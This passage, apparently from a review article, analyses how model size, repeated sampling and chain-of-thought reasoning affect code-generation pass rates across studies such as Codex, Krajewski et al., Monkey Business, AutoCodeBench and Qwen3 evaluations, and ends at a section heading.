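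Small models solve many problems so rarely that an ordinary evaluation scores them at zero, so a scaling law fitted to those scores misses any improvement too small to register. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) addresses this with PassUntil, which draws enormous numbers of samples from small models to measure pass rates too low to detect with one sample per problem. The researchers used it to predict the code-generation score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training began, with an error of 0.05%. They also found some tasks on which improvement accelerated in a way the standard scaling formula could not fit.

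### A joint law for training compute and samples

The largest of these experiments, by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, covers 130 training runs with models from about 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The main series had 20 training tokens per parameter, so data grew in step with size, but other runs had ratios from about 10 up to 160. This variation allowed the team to estimate the effects of size and data separately. For N parameters and D training tokens, they modeled the single-sample pass rate Q as

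−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

For HumanEval, the fitted constants are A = 2,985, α = 0.37, B = 1,341 and β = 0.30. The formula predicts a pass rate of 7% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens. Training the same model on 100 billion tokens raises the predicted rate to 14%, and a 10-billion-parameter model trained on the same 100 billion tokens reaches 30%. Of the 23-point rise, 7 points come from data and 16 from parameters, although the two steps are closer in log-odds, at about 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers held out the runs that used the most compute and those with the highest ratio of tokens to parameters, the formula's average error across benchmarks was 1.8 percentage points.

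The effect of model size on coding depends on the mixture of training data, and size helps only if that mixture contains relevant material. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, with budgets up to 6×10²¹ operations. These models improved normally on general-knowledge benchmarks, but on code and mathematics they stayed at the level of random guessing at every size. Similarly, in the Codex experiments, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training on code solved none of the HumanEval problems with one sample.

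To bring in repeated sampling, Krajewski and colleagues measured pass@k on HumanEval across their training budgets. With Q now standing for pass@k and C for training compute, their law is

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k,

with constants fitted afresh. The first three terms on the right are familiar. For a fixed model they give a power law in k, and for a fixed k they give a power law in compute.

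The last term, the product, makes each of these exponents depend on the other quantity. For a given model, the slope of the line against ln k is β + δ·ln C. If δ were zero, every model would have the same slope, and multiplying training compute by a given factor would always have the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by some fixed factor. Krajewski and colleagues found that the slope steepens as compute increases. To use invented numbers, suppose −ln Q falls as k^(−0.2) for one model and as k^(−0.3) for another trained with a hundred times the compute. Taking ten times as many samples then cuts −ln Q by 37% for the first model and by 50% for the second. Likewise, extra training compute cuts −ln Q by a larger factor at a hundred samples than at one.

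The researchers fitted this law to results from models trained with less than 6×10²¹ operations, using at most 32 samples, then tested it on the remaining data. The mean absolute error was 2.8 percentage points on the test data and 1.1 points on the data used for fitting. The law has only four constants, and this error is small enough to make it useful for planning.

The law is less convincing as an explanation. Krajewski and colleagues motivate it with a lower bound on the chance of success in k attempts, kq·e^(−kq), where q is the single-sample pass rate. This bound is close to the true value only while kq is small. As kq grows, the bound peaks at 37% and then falls toward zero, while the true pass rate rises toward 100%. The argument also assumes that every problem has the same q, although power laws in k arise from the spread of difficulty across problems. The researchers describe the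 law as empirical and leave open how it relates to problem difficulty.

The steepening does not necessarily mean that larger models gain more from sampling either, because, as the previous section showed, a pure sideways shift looks like a steeper slope on this scale. In the Codex family, for example, the exponent of −ln(pass@k) between one sample and a hundred is 0.10 for the smallest model, 0.15 for the 300-million-parameter model, 0.24 for the 2.5-billion-parameter model and 0.29 for the largest. Yet the curves of the two middle models nearly coincide when k is multiplied by ten for one of them. Krajewski and colleagues released their evaluation results, so others can try the same test on a much larger family.

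Their experiments were also limited to base models, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and included no mixture-of-experts models. Their second coding benchmark, LBPP, is harder than HumanEval, and only the larger models scored high enough on it for the results to be informative. Predictions of the largest models' pass@1 from smaller models were off by 1.7 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on LBPP, but LBPP scores were so low that the relative error there was 13%.

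### The Pythia models on mathematics

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* carries the same idea to far more samples, up to 10,000 per problem. The tasks were all mathematics: 128 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 128 competition problems from MATH. The models were eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with several checkpoints saved during the training of each. For each k, the researchers fitted

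−ln(pass@k) = E + F/C^α,

where E, F and α may all change with k. E is a floor that no amount of training compute would remove.

On GSM8K, the exponent α rose from about 0.12 at one sample to 0.375 at 10,000. Ten times the training compute therefore removes 24% of the part above the floor at one sample and 58% at 10,000. The floor itself fell from about 2 at one sample to almost zero by 100 samples. On MATH, α was about 0.58 at 10,000 samples.

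The floor of 2 describes the Pythia models and their training recipe, and is weak evidence of how hard the school problems are for language models in general. If it applied to all models, none could solve more than e^(−2), or 14%, of the problems with one sample, but GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, after training that included part of the benchmark's practice problems.

The exponent can also rise with the number of samples even if training and sampling do not reinforce each other. For example, suppose the solve probabilities follow a Beta(1, β) distribution, where β starts at 1,000 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Halving β has the same effect on pass@k as doubling the number of samples, at every k. But −ln(pass@k) equals ln(1 + β/k), which falls by 10% at one sample, from 6.9 to 6.2, and by 49% at 10,000 samples, from 0.095 to 0.049. The corresponding compute exponents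 are about 0.05 and 0.29, a sixfold rise, although the extra training is equivalent to doubling the samples in both cases. Lucky guesses of numerical answers further complicate the Pythia results.

The checkpoints vary in both size and training tokens, so the researchers could also fit a law with separate terms for the two, as Krajewski and colleagues did. It matched the data more closely than the compute law but was no better at predicting the largest model. They proved that it reduces to the compute law when each compute budget is split optimally between parameters and tokens. A model with too many or too few parameters for its data performs worse than the compute law predicts, and a large mismatch can waste most of the budget. Most models will be far from the best split in any model family that fixes the data and varies only the size, as Codex did.

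The researchers also tested how far such laws extrapolate. Predictions for the largest Pythia model became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of its training compute, or about 30 for predictions at 10,000 samples. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute, but it used selected problems, grouped them by difficulty, and averaged the logarithms of pass rates on individual problems. The Pythia researchers suggest that such selection and grouping may make forecasts more accurate.

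### Ladders from 2026

Studies of newer model families have not yet repeated the Codex measurement. Roberts and colleagues explicitly modeled repeated sampling and fitted their scaling laws to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters. However, they included no coding tasks, because they chose tasks simple enough for small base models, such as completing a sentence or answering an elementary science question.

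One of their two formulas differs from Apple's in how it combines size and samples. It adds a term G/k^γ to the usual terms for parameters and training tokens, with no product of compute and k. Under this formula, going from one sample to a hundred lowers the average of −ln(pass@k) by the same amount for every model. That cannot be true of a model that already solves nearly everything with one sample, because it has almost nothing left to gain. The second formula avoids this problem by modeling the solve probabilities with a Beta distribution whose mean and spread both depend on the model's loss, so the benefit of sampling can change with size. Both formulas led to much the same advice on how to train models, so the advice does not depend much on which one is right.

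*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) evaluates code on HumanEval and a second set of short problems, MBPP, in 17 programming languages including Python. It measures bits per byte, which is how improbable the reference solution is under the model, in bits, divided by the solution's length in bytes. It does not run any generated programs. Measuring bits per byte takes far less compute than drawing and testing a hundred samples, and it gives a usable signal even for models too weak to solve any of the problems.

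Evidence is mixed on whether such a measure can substitute for pass rates. In the Pythia experiments, the probability a model assigned to reference solutions predicted pass@k about as well as training compute did. The fitted relationship also stayed stable when the researchers used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Krajewski and colleagues had less success with a two-step method that predicts a model's loss from its training compute and then its accuracy from the loss. Its error averaged more than 4 percentage points across their benchmarks, compared with 1.5 for predicting accuracy directly, because errors in the first step grew in the second. Neither group tested whether the probability of a reference program predicts pass@100 on code. A model can assign the reference a low probability and still solve the problem another way, and with a hundred samples it has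 many chances to do so.

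## Measurements on released models

Few laboratories train a whole family of models just to compare sizes, because it is much cheaper to use models that developers have already released. A researcher takes a family published in several sizes, such as Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and runs every size on the same problems. To obtain a sampling curve, the researcher draws more samples from one model. Because these studies only run the models, they can use larger and better models than most training experiments and can draw thousands of samples per problem.

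Comparing two released models of the same family may not isolate the effect of size, because the models may differ in other ways. Their developer may have trained them on different amounts or mixtures of data. The small model may have learned partly from the large one's answers (distillation), which narrows the gap between them. Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning done after initial training, may also have helped one size more than the other.

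Such differences can matter as much as size. On AutoCodeBench, Chou and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models from different families, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their pass@1 ranged from 19.3% to 33.4%, a spread of 14 points. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 13 points to pass@1. Comparing sizes within a family avoids some of this variation, but people outside the developer can't tell how much.

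### Ten thousand samples per problem

In the largest sampling experiment of this kind, published in 2024, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 Python programs from each model for each of the 140 CodeContests test problems that have no images. Five models solved at least one problem: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The Pythia models solved none. The temperature was 0.6 for all models and all numbers of samples.

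The best-known result is Gemma-2B's rise from 0.02% to 7.1%. The model wrote 1.4 million programs for 140 problems, and roughly 280 of them were correct. Those programs solved only ten problems (7.1% of 140), so the curve behind this rise depends on very few problems.

To summarize the curves, Brown and colleagues fitted

c = exp(a·k^b),

where c is pass@k and both constants are negative. This is the power law for −ln(pass@k) from the section on probability theory, with the signs written differently. They borrowed the form from OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and put the number of samples in place of training compute. The constant a fixes the starting point, since pass@1 is e^a, and b determines how quickly −ln(pass@k) shrinks. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, a master's thesis by the study's lead author, gives the constants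 for each model. The pass rates in the table follow from the formula.

| Model | a | b | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | −8.54 | −0.14 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-7B | −4.56 | −0.13 | 1.0% | 8.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3.88 | −0.11 | 2.1% | 9.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −2.52 | −0.11 | 8.0% | 21.9% | 40.1% |

The formula differs from the measured curve by an average of 0.2 percentage points for one Llama model and 0.6 for the other. It is less accurate for Gemma-2B, where it gives 9.5% at 10,000 samples and the measured value is 7.1%.

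Going from one sample to 10,000 raises the larger Llama model's pass rate by 32 points and the smaller one's by 22. In log-odds, the smaller model gains more, 2.7 compared with 2.0. On HumanEval, however, the two largest Codex models had the largest gains in both points and log-odds. Whether large models benefit more from sampling therefore depends on the benchmark and on whether gains are measured in points or log-odds.

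The power-law formula also extrapolates fairly well. Brown fitted it to pass rates for up to 100 samples and predicted pass@10,000 with an average error of 2.5 points, excluding a set of formal proofs that it fitted badly. An alternative modeled the benchmark as a mixture of five groups, each made up of equally hard problems. It matched the complete curves closely but was off by 23 points on average when extrapolating, because a few groups cannot represent the long tail of hard problems that the first hundred samples rarely solve. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on CodeContests, the mixture missed by 79 points and the power law by 3.

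### Sliding one curve onto another

Brown and colleagues noticed that the curves within a family looked like horizontally shifted copies of one another. To check this, they set an anchor pass rate c to the best pass@1 in the family. For each model, they found the number of samples needed to reach c and divided all its sample counts by that number. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve left until it passes through c at k = 1.

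For Llama 3 on CodeContests the anchor was 7%, and the curves had similar shapes after the shift. The fitted constants make it possible to put a number on the distance between them. When two models have the same b, the smaller one needs

(a_small / a_large)^(1/|b|)

times as many samples as the larger one, whatever the value of k. For the two instruction-tuned Llama models this is (3.88/2.52)^(1/0.11), or about 50. One sample from the 70-billion-parameter model is worth about 50 from the model with 8 billion.

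The figure of 50 is rough because the thesis rounds b to two decimals. Rounding in the two exponents means the multiple at a hundred large-model samples could be anywhere from about 30 to 95. For the Gemma models, the formulas imply a multiple of 88 at one sample from the larger model and 64 at a hundred. But if the measured 7.1% replaces the formula's value for Gemma-2B at 10,000 samples, the multiple at that point is about 150. These data cannot show whether the multiple rises or falls with more samples.

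The general statement that the curves are parallel is less well supported for code than for mathematics. The published overlays cover three model families on mathematics but only Llama 3 on CodeContests, where two of the three models are the same size and differ only in post-training. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues have released the samples, including those from Gemma, in *Monkey Business*, so anyone can extend the test.

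Faulty tests may also distort the curves at large k. Some CodeContests problems allow several correct outputs while the tests accept only one, and some automatically generated test inputs violate the problem's constraints. A correct program then passes only if it also happens to produce the expected output. More samples make such a match more likely, but the resulting gain is weak evidence of the model's ability to solve the problem.

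### Model size on AutoCodeBench

AutoCodeBench covers many more model sizes. The team at Tencent that built it used language models for nearly every step:

1. DeepSeek-V3 turned code snippets from public GitHub projects into complete, self-contained programs, and a sandbox confirmed that they ran.
2. The model wrote test inputs, and running the program on them supplied the expected outputs. This avoids asking a model to work out the answers itself.
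3. Only then did the model write the problem description, working backward from the program and its tests.
4. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempted each problem ten times, and the team discarded those it solved every time. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, removed problems whose tests did not match the description, and a final selection balanced the topics.

The team translated problems from six of the benchmark's 20 programming languages into the other 14. The benchmark is hard, since DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite failed all ten attempts on 62% of the problems.

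Chou and colleagues concluded that the effect of model size varies considerably between families and is steepest for Qwen3 in thinking mode. The table, based on their scores, shows the rise in pass@1 per tenfold increase in parameters, with each family split into size ranges where possible.

| Family | Parameters | pass@1 | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 to 7 billion | 10.3% to 22.5% | 18 | 1.4 |
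| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 to 32 billion | 22.5% to 35.8% | 20 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 to 33 billion | 20.5% to 28.5% | 12 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 1.7 to 8 billion | 7.9% to 23.3% | 23 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 8 to 32 billion | 23.3% to 31.0% | 13 | 0.7 |

Over its whole range of sizes, Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate rises by about 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 12 for DeepSeek-Coder. The difference remains when both families are compared between roughly 7 and 33 billion parameters, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 3,920 problems, a pass rate near 35% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so each family's gain per tenfold increase over this narrower range is uncertain by about 1.5 points.

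But the slope can vary within a family. Qwen3 without thinking gains 23 points per tenfold increase in size at the small end and 13 at the large end, which is close to DeepSeek-Coder's gain. Anyone who compares families without accounting for their size ranges can mistake this flattening for a difference between developers. When pass rates are expressed in log-odds, the gains shrink with size in both Qwen families, as they did in Codex.

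Two model sizes are too few to draw a curve, and size can help much more in some languages than in others. Between DeepSeek-Coder's two sizes, the pass rate rises from 47.5% to 67.7% in Elixir but falls from 15.5% to 14.5% in Julia. Each language has only about 200 problems, so a change of a few points means little, but a rise of 20 points is more than noise.

### How the benchmark shapes the size curve

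Discarding easy problems makes the differences between models look larger. Chou and colleagues tracked the pass rates of five models through the filtering steps on a sample of 3,600 problems in six languages. Before any filtering, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51.4% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 39.9%. After the team removed the problems that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite always solved, the rates were 31.6% and 17.1%. The gap grew from 11.5 to 14.5 points, and in log-odds from 0.47 to 0.81. Both models had solved nearly all of the removed problems, which made up a larger share of the problems the weaker model had solved. The same effect presumably makes pass rates rise more steeply with model size within one family.

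In less common languages, the filter also left in many problems that stronger models find easy, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is poor at those languages. At least one tested model solved 97.5% of the Elixir problems, but only 63.3% of those in Python. Chou and colleagues suggest that this is why pass rates differ more between model sizes in the less common languages. In Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, a tenfold increase in size raises the pass rate by 13 points in Python and 21 in Dart.

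One DeepSeek model wrote the problems and another removed the ones it found easy, which might favor or penalize DeepSeek's other models. The team hoped the biases from writing and filtering would partly cancel out, and judged the remaining bias to be small. Their check did not compare small and large DeepSeek-Coder models, so it cannot rule out an effect on that family's slope.

Many of the problems that no model solves may be flawed. Six annotators checked problems in six languages and judged 87.6% of them valid. Across the whole benchmark, at least one model solved 74.8% of the problems. Most models made only one attempt, so pass@k might well exceed that figure with more samples. Even if the remaining quarter were all impossible, that would not explain why Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder differ. Dividing every score by 0.748 would raise the gain per tenfold increase in size from 1.2 to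 1.3 in log-odds for Qwen2.5-Coder as a whole, and from 0.6 to 0.7 for DeepSeek-Coder.

Later versions confirm that some failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Chou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee the quality of the problems or the completeness of the tests. Tencent then released *AutoCodeBench-V2*, a refined set of 1,000 problems. An update on February 17, 2026 fixed several bugs, and every model's score went up.

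### Newer models and the size gap

The ICLR version adds newer models, some of which are hard to place on a size curve. Qwen3-Next is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Without thinking, it scored 39.6%, well above the 31.0% of the older Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, all of them active. Extending the older Qwen3 curve from 32 to 80 billion parameters gives about 36%, so Qwen3-Next is a little above the curve when measured by total parameters. Measured by active parameters, it is far above the curve, which does not pass 23% until 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-Next also had newer training, so the comparison does not show which count predicts the pass rate better.

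*CodeScaler* (2026), a paper on models that score programs without running them, includes a cleaner comparison of two sizes. It reports results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, averaged over eight samples per problem. It also gives results for both models after reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests.

| Benchmark | Base, 8 billion | Base, 14 billion | Gap in log-odds | After reinforcement learning, 8 billion | After reinforcement learning, 14 billion | Gap in log-odds |
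|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 13.8% | 21.4% | 0.53 | 23.6% | 25.9% | 0.13 |
| CodeContests | 19.0% | 26.3% | 0.42 | 32.0% | 34.3% | 0.10 |
| MBPP | 61.7% | 71.1% | 0.42 | 76.0% | 75.5% | −0.03 |
| Codeforces | 5.4% | 8.5% | 0.49 | 16.4% | 20.8% | 0.29 |

The gap between the base models ranges from 3 percentage points on Codeforces to 9 on MBPP. In log-odds, the gap is nearly the same on all four benchmarks, between 0.42 and 0.53. Most of the variation in percentage points is therefore due to the benchmarks' different starting pass rates.

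Reinforcement learning then narrowed the gap on every benchmark and closed it on MBPP. A researcher comparing the two models could therefore find a large effect of size or almost none, depending on which versions they download. Few comparisons of released models can separate the effect of size from that of training, because developers often publish only the final version or do not say how they trained each size. Two sizes and one training recipe are too little evidence to show that reinforcement learning generally narrows the gap.

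### Do larger models have steeper sampling curves?

Chou and colleagues also compared sampling curves on AutoCodeBench. Three models improved at similar rates as the number of samples grew, and the team concluded that repeated sampling helps consistently regardless of model size. Three models are a small basis for that conclusion, and whether their gains count as similar depends on the scale used to measure them. The ICLR version leaves this comparison out of its main text.

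Extra attempts can help a stronger model more when they are not independent. In a separate experiment, models saw the error messages from their failed programs and tried again, up to three times. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 35.8% to 47.4%, and Qwen3-8B from 23.3% to 30.2%, gains of 0.48 and 0.35 in log-odds. Most of the improvement came from the first retry. Each retry starts from new information, unlike the independent samples discussed here, so the result does not conflict with models having similar sampling curves.

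Brown and colleagues reported parallel sampling curves. This seems to conflict with the HumanEval results of Krajewski and colleagues, whose curves were steeper for models with more training compute.

A difference in scale is the obvious suspect, because Krajewski and colleagues compared slopes of −ln(pass@k), on which a sideways shift can look like a steeper slope. The mathematics results show that both descriptions can fit the same data. Brown reports that curves within each family have similar shapes after the shift, yet the magnitude of the fitted b rises from 0.18 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.35 for the largest, and from 0.38 to 0.45 between the two Gemma models. (The thesis also says that b is very similar within a family, which is true of Llama 3 but hardly of Pythia.)

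On CodeContests, however, the choice of scale is not a full explanation. The exponents in the table above are measured on the same scale that Krajewski and colleagues used, but they do not rise with model size. They are 0.11 for both instruction-tuned Llama models, and 0.14 and 0.13 for Gemma.

The range of k also explains little of the difference between the exponents. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to at most 32 samples, while Brown and colleagues went up to 10,000. These ranges could give different exponents if the CodeContests curves became flatter or steeper as k grew, but one exponent fits the whole Llama curves to within a fraction of a percentage point on average. The largest discrepancy is at the start of the 70-billion-parameter model's curve, where the formula gives 8% and the anchor used in the overlay suggests about 7%. Correcting for that raises the exponent over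 the first hundred samples only to about 0.12.

The Codex results suggest that the two Llama models are far enough apart in size to reveal the trend seen across Apple's 48 training budgets. Codex's HumanEval exponent rose from 0.15 at 300 million parameters to 0.24 at 2.5 billion, about the same size ratio as between the two Llama models. A change that large would have been easy to see on CodeContests. But with only two pairs of models, either pair could be unusual, and differences in post-training could have hidden a trend.

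The benchmarks themselves are a better explanation. On HumanEval, the sampling curves bend because −ln(pass@k) falls with a larger exponent as the number of samples grows. For the 300-million-parameter Codex model, the exponent is 0.11 between one and ten samples and 0.20 between ten and a hundred. For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, it is 0.17 and 0.30 over the same ranges. The small model's exponent between ten and a hundred samples is close to the large model's between one and ten, as the tenfold shift along the sample axis between their curves implies.

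On CodeContests, the curve is almost straight over four orders of magnitude, so a sideways shift leaves the slope unchanged. The curve is probably this straight because programming contest problems vary more in difficulty. These models start to run out of unsolved HumanEval problems within a hundred samples, while CodeContests still has many problems that they solve once in thousands of attempts or never.

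A sideways shift can therefore account for both findings, so they may not conflict. One objection is that Krajewski and colleagues describe their curves for each training budget as roughly straight, and straight lines with different slopes cannot be shifted copies of one another. However, it is easy to mistake a gentle bend for a straight line over a range of only 32 samples.

Even if the curves are shifted copies, the size of the shift varies. When one model is about eight or nine times the size of another, one sample from the larger matches the pass rate of about ten from the smaller for Codex on HumanEval, and about fifty for Llama 3 on CodeContests. The model families differ as well as the benchmarks, so problem difficulty may not fully explain the gap. But a ratio measured on short functions could be badly wrong for contest problems.

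## Does chain-of-thought help larger models more?

A model can also raise its pass rate by writing out its reasoning before it writes the program. Chou and colleagues concluded from AutoCodeBench that this chain-of-thought reasoning "particularly benefits larger models". If so, tests without reasoning understate how much extra parameters can raise pass rates. Their scores only partly support the claim. Reasoning adds more percentage points to the pass rates of larger Qwen3 models, but most of that trend disappears when the gains are measured in log-odds. Among the models they tested both with and without reasoning, the strongest gained the least.

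The term covers three different practices:

- A step-by-step prompt adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and the model then writes both the reasoning and the program.
- Supplied reasoning comes from another model, usually a stronger one. The model under test reads it and writes only the program.
- A thinking mode is the result of training, often by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Some models let the user switch it off.

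The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) also separates prompting methods from training on chain-of-thought text. This distinction matters because the benefit of chain-of-thought can grow with model size under one practice and shrink under another.

### The size threshold of 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models of about 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than without it. The evidence came mainly from math word problems, and the models had no special training in reasoning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) expressed the same threshold as about 10²³ operations of training compute. A survey, *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023), put the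 threshold at about 10 billion parameters. It also noted that small models could learn to reason from examples, though they lost some of their other abilities.

Models no longer need to exceed a certain size to benefit from chain-of-thought. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench. It solved 3.6% of the problems without chain-of-thought and 12.3% with it.

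The compute threshold has held up better. The Qwen3 training set had 36 trillion tokens. If the smallest model was trained on all of them, its training took 6 × 0.6 billion × 36 trillion operations, or about 1.3×10²³, just above the 2022 figure. That may be a coincidence, because the model was also trained to reason using answers from larger Qwen3 models.

### Thinking modes on AutoCodeBench

The table shows AutoCodeBench pass rates for models that Chou and colleagues tested with and without thinking. The Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and the two Claude models can each run in both modes, but the 235-billion-parameter entry compares two separately trained models, one for direct answers and one for thinking.

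| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 11.2% | 3.3 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.3% | 28.5% | 5.2 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 28.6% | 37.6% | 9.0 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 31.0% | 41.7% | 10.7 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 43.1% | 47.7% | 4.6 | 1.11 | 0.19 |
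| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 51.1% | 1.8 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 1.5 | 1.03 | 0.06 |

From 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, thinking's gain in percentage points more than triples, but the relative gain is largest for the smallest model. Most of the growth in points comes from the models' different pass rates without thinking. If thinking had raised every model's log-odds of passing by exactly 0.40, the four gains would have been 3.4, 7.9, 8.8 and 9.1 points.

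Chou and colleagues based their claim on the size curve, which is steepest for Qwen3 with thinking. Between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size adds 24 points with thinking and 18 without. In log-odds, the slopes are 1.36 with thinking and 1.30 without.

The benefit of chain-of-thought may still grow somewhat above 8 billion parameters. The log-odds gain rises from 0.27 at 8 billion to 0.47 at 32 billion, which is more than sampling error would readily explain. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model gains 0.39, so the trend does not hold over the whole range. Part of the dip at 8 billion comes from one language, Racket, where chain-of-thought cut the model's pass rate from 23.5% to 13.3%. Without Racket, the four gains are about 0.39, 0.31, 0.39 and 0.47.

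Impossible problems could make the increase in chain-of-thought's benefit with model size look smaller than it is. If every problem that no model solved is flawed, the highest achievable pass rate is 74.8%, and the gains in log-odds relative to that ceiling are 0.40, 0.31, 0.49 and 0.58. This correction somewhat strengthens the case that chain-of-thought helps larger models more.

The four Qwen3 models also gain from chain-of-thought on AutoCodeBench-Lite, a subset of 1,586 problems that at least two models solved. The gains are 3.5, 7.5, 12.9 and 15.3 points, or 0.43, 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64 in log-odds. However, Chou and colleagues chose the subset using the tested models' results and dropped the problems that most models solved, which probably widens the gaps between modes, as the earlier filtering did between models.

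The Claude models' small gains are harder to explain by a ceiling. Even on the Lite subset, where every problem is known to be solvable, thinking adds only 2.8 points for Opus 4 and 2.2 for Sonnet 4. Training is a more likely reason, since a model that already answers well without thinking has less to gain from it. The same may apply to the 235-billion-parameter pair, whose direct-answer model received its own training. Anthropic has not published its models' sizes, so their results can't extend the Qwen3 size curve, but they do show that a stronger model does not necessarily gain more from thinking.

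### Thinking modes on contest problems

Yang and colleagues tested eight Qwen3 models in both modes on LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025. Two are mixture-of-experts models, labeled here with their active parameter counts.

| Parameters | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.6% | 12.3% | 8.7 | 3.4 | 1.32 |
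| 1.7 billion | 11.6% | 33.2% | 21.6 | 2.9 | 1.33 |
| 4 billion | 21.3% | 54.2% | 32.9 | 2.5 | 1.48 |
| 8 billion | 22.8% | 57.5% | 34.7 | 2.5 | 1.52 |
| 14 billion | 29.0% | 63.5% | 34.5 | 2.2 | 1.45 |
| 30 billion (3 active) | 29.8% | 62.6% | 32.8 | 2.1 | 1.37 |
| 32 billion | 31.3% | 65.7% | 34.4 | 2.1 | 1.44 |
| 235 billion (22 active) | 35.3% | 70.7% | 35.4 | 2.0 | 1.49 |

The point gain from chain-of-thought quadruples between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then stays between 33 and 35 points up to 235 billion. The gain is nearly constant over the whole range in log-odds and falls steadily as a ratio. A researcher who tested only the three smallest models and measured the gain in points would conclude that chain-of-thought helps larger models much more.

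A rough comparison of DeepSeek's models gives a similar result. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also gives scores for V3, which answers directly, and R1, which writes out a chain of thought first. Both have 671 billion parameters. V3 scored 33.1% and R1 scored 64.3%, a gain of 31 points, or 1.29 in log-odds. That is slightly less than the gain of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Ratings on the contest site Codeforces, which use the Elo system from chess, provide a further check. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so the scale does not compress gains at the top or bottom. For six models ranging from 4 to 235 billion total parameters, thinking added 829, 675, 566, 707, 624 and 669 rating points, in order of size. The smallest model gained the most, and gains showed no upward trend with size. Each model had up to eight attempts per problem, so the ratings reflect repeated sampling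 as well as thinking.

The large gains on LiveCodeBench partly reflect differences in prompts and sampling settings. Without thinking, the models received the benchmark's standard prompt, which required them to return only the program, so they could not write even a short plan first. Yang and colleagues removed that restriction in thinking mode. They also penalized tokens that had already appeared, but only in the direct answers, which could hurt programs because they constantly repeat variable names. If these differences affect all model sizes about equally, they inflate the gains without creating a trend across sizes, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

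Differences in training make it even harder to attribute the table's results to size. The 32- and 235-billion-parameter models went through a full four-stage process of learning to think. The six smaller models learned from those two, first by imitating their answers in both modes and then by matching their token probabilities. This could explain why a 4-billion-parameter model gains as much as one with 235 billion. In an experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, learning from a larger model gave a LiveCodeBench score of 60.3%, compared with 52.9% for reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The plateau at 4 billion might therefore start at a larger size in a family whose small models did not learn from larger ones.

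### Newer models

Model families released in 2026 are harder to compare because thinking is no longer simply on or off. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two model sizes, Pro and Flash, each with three settings: no thinking, high effort and maximum effort. At maximum effort, even the smaller Flash model surpassed the previous best open model on code and mathematics. A small model can evidently make good use of long reasoning, but the measured gain from thinking now depends on which effort setting the researcher picks.

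Thinking can make a larger model worse at some parts of building web pages. *WebCompass* (2026) compares direct-answer and thinking versions of models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Thinking raised both models' scores for producing pages that run, with the smaller model's rising from 41.8 to 63.9. But the larger model's score for how fully the page implements the specification fell from 42.1 to 35.0, while the smaller model's barely changed.

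The researchers found that the larger thinking model often left out required features. They attribute this to its much longer reasoning, which puts a lot of text between the specification and the code, but they did not test this explanation by shortening the reasoning. The smaller model's score also had less room to fall, since it was only about 21 on the specification with thinking.

### The benchmark matters more than the size

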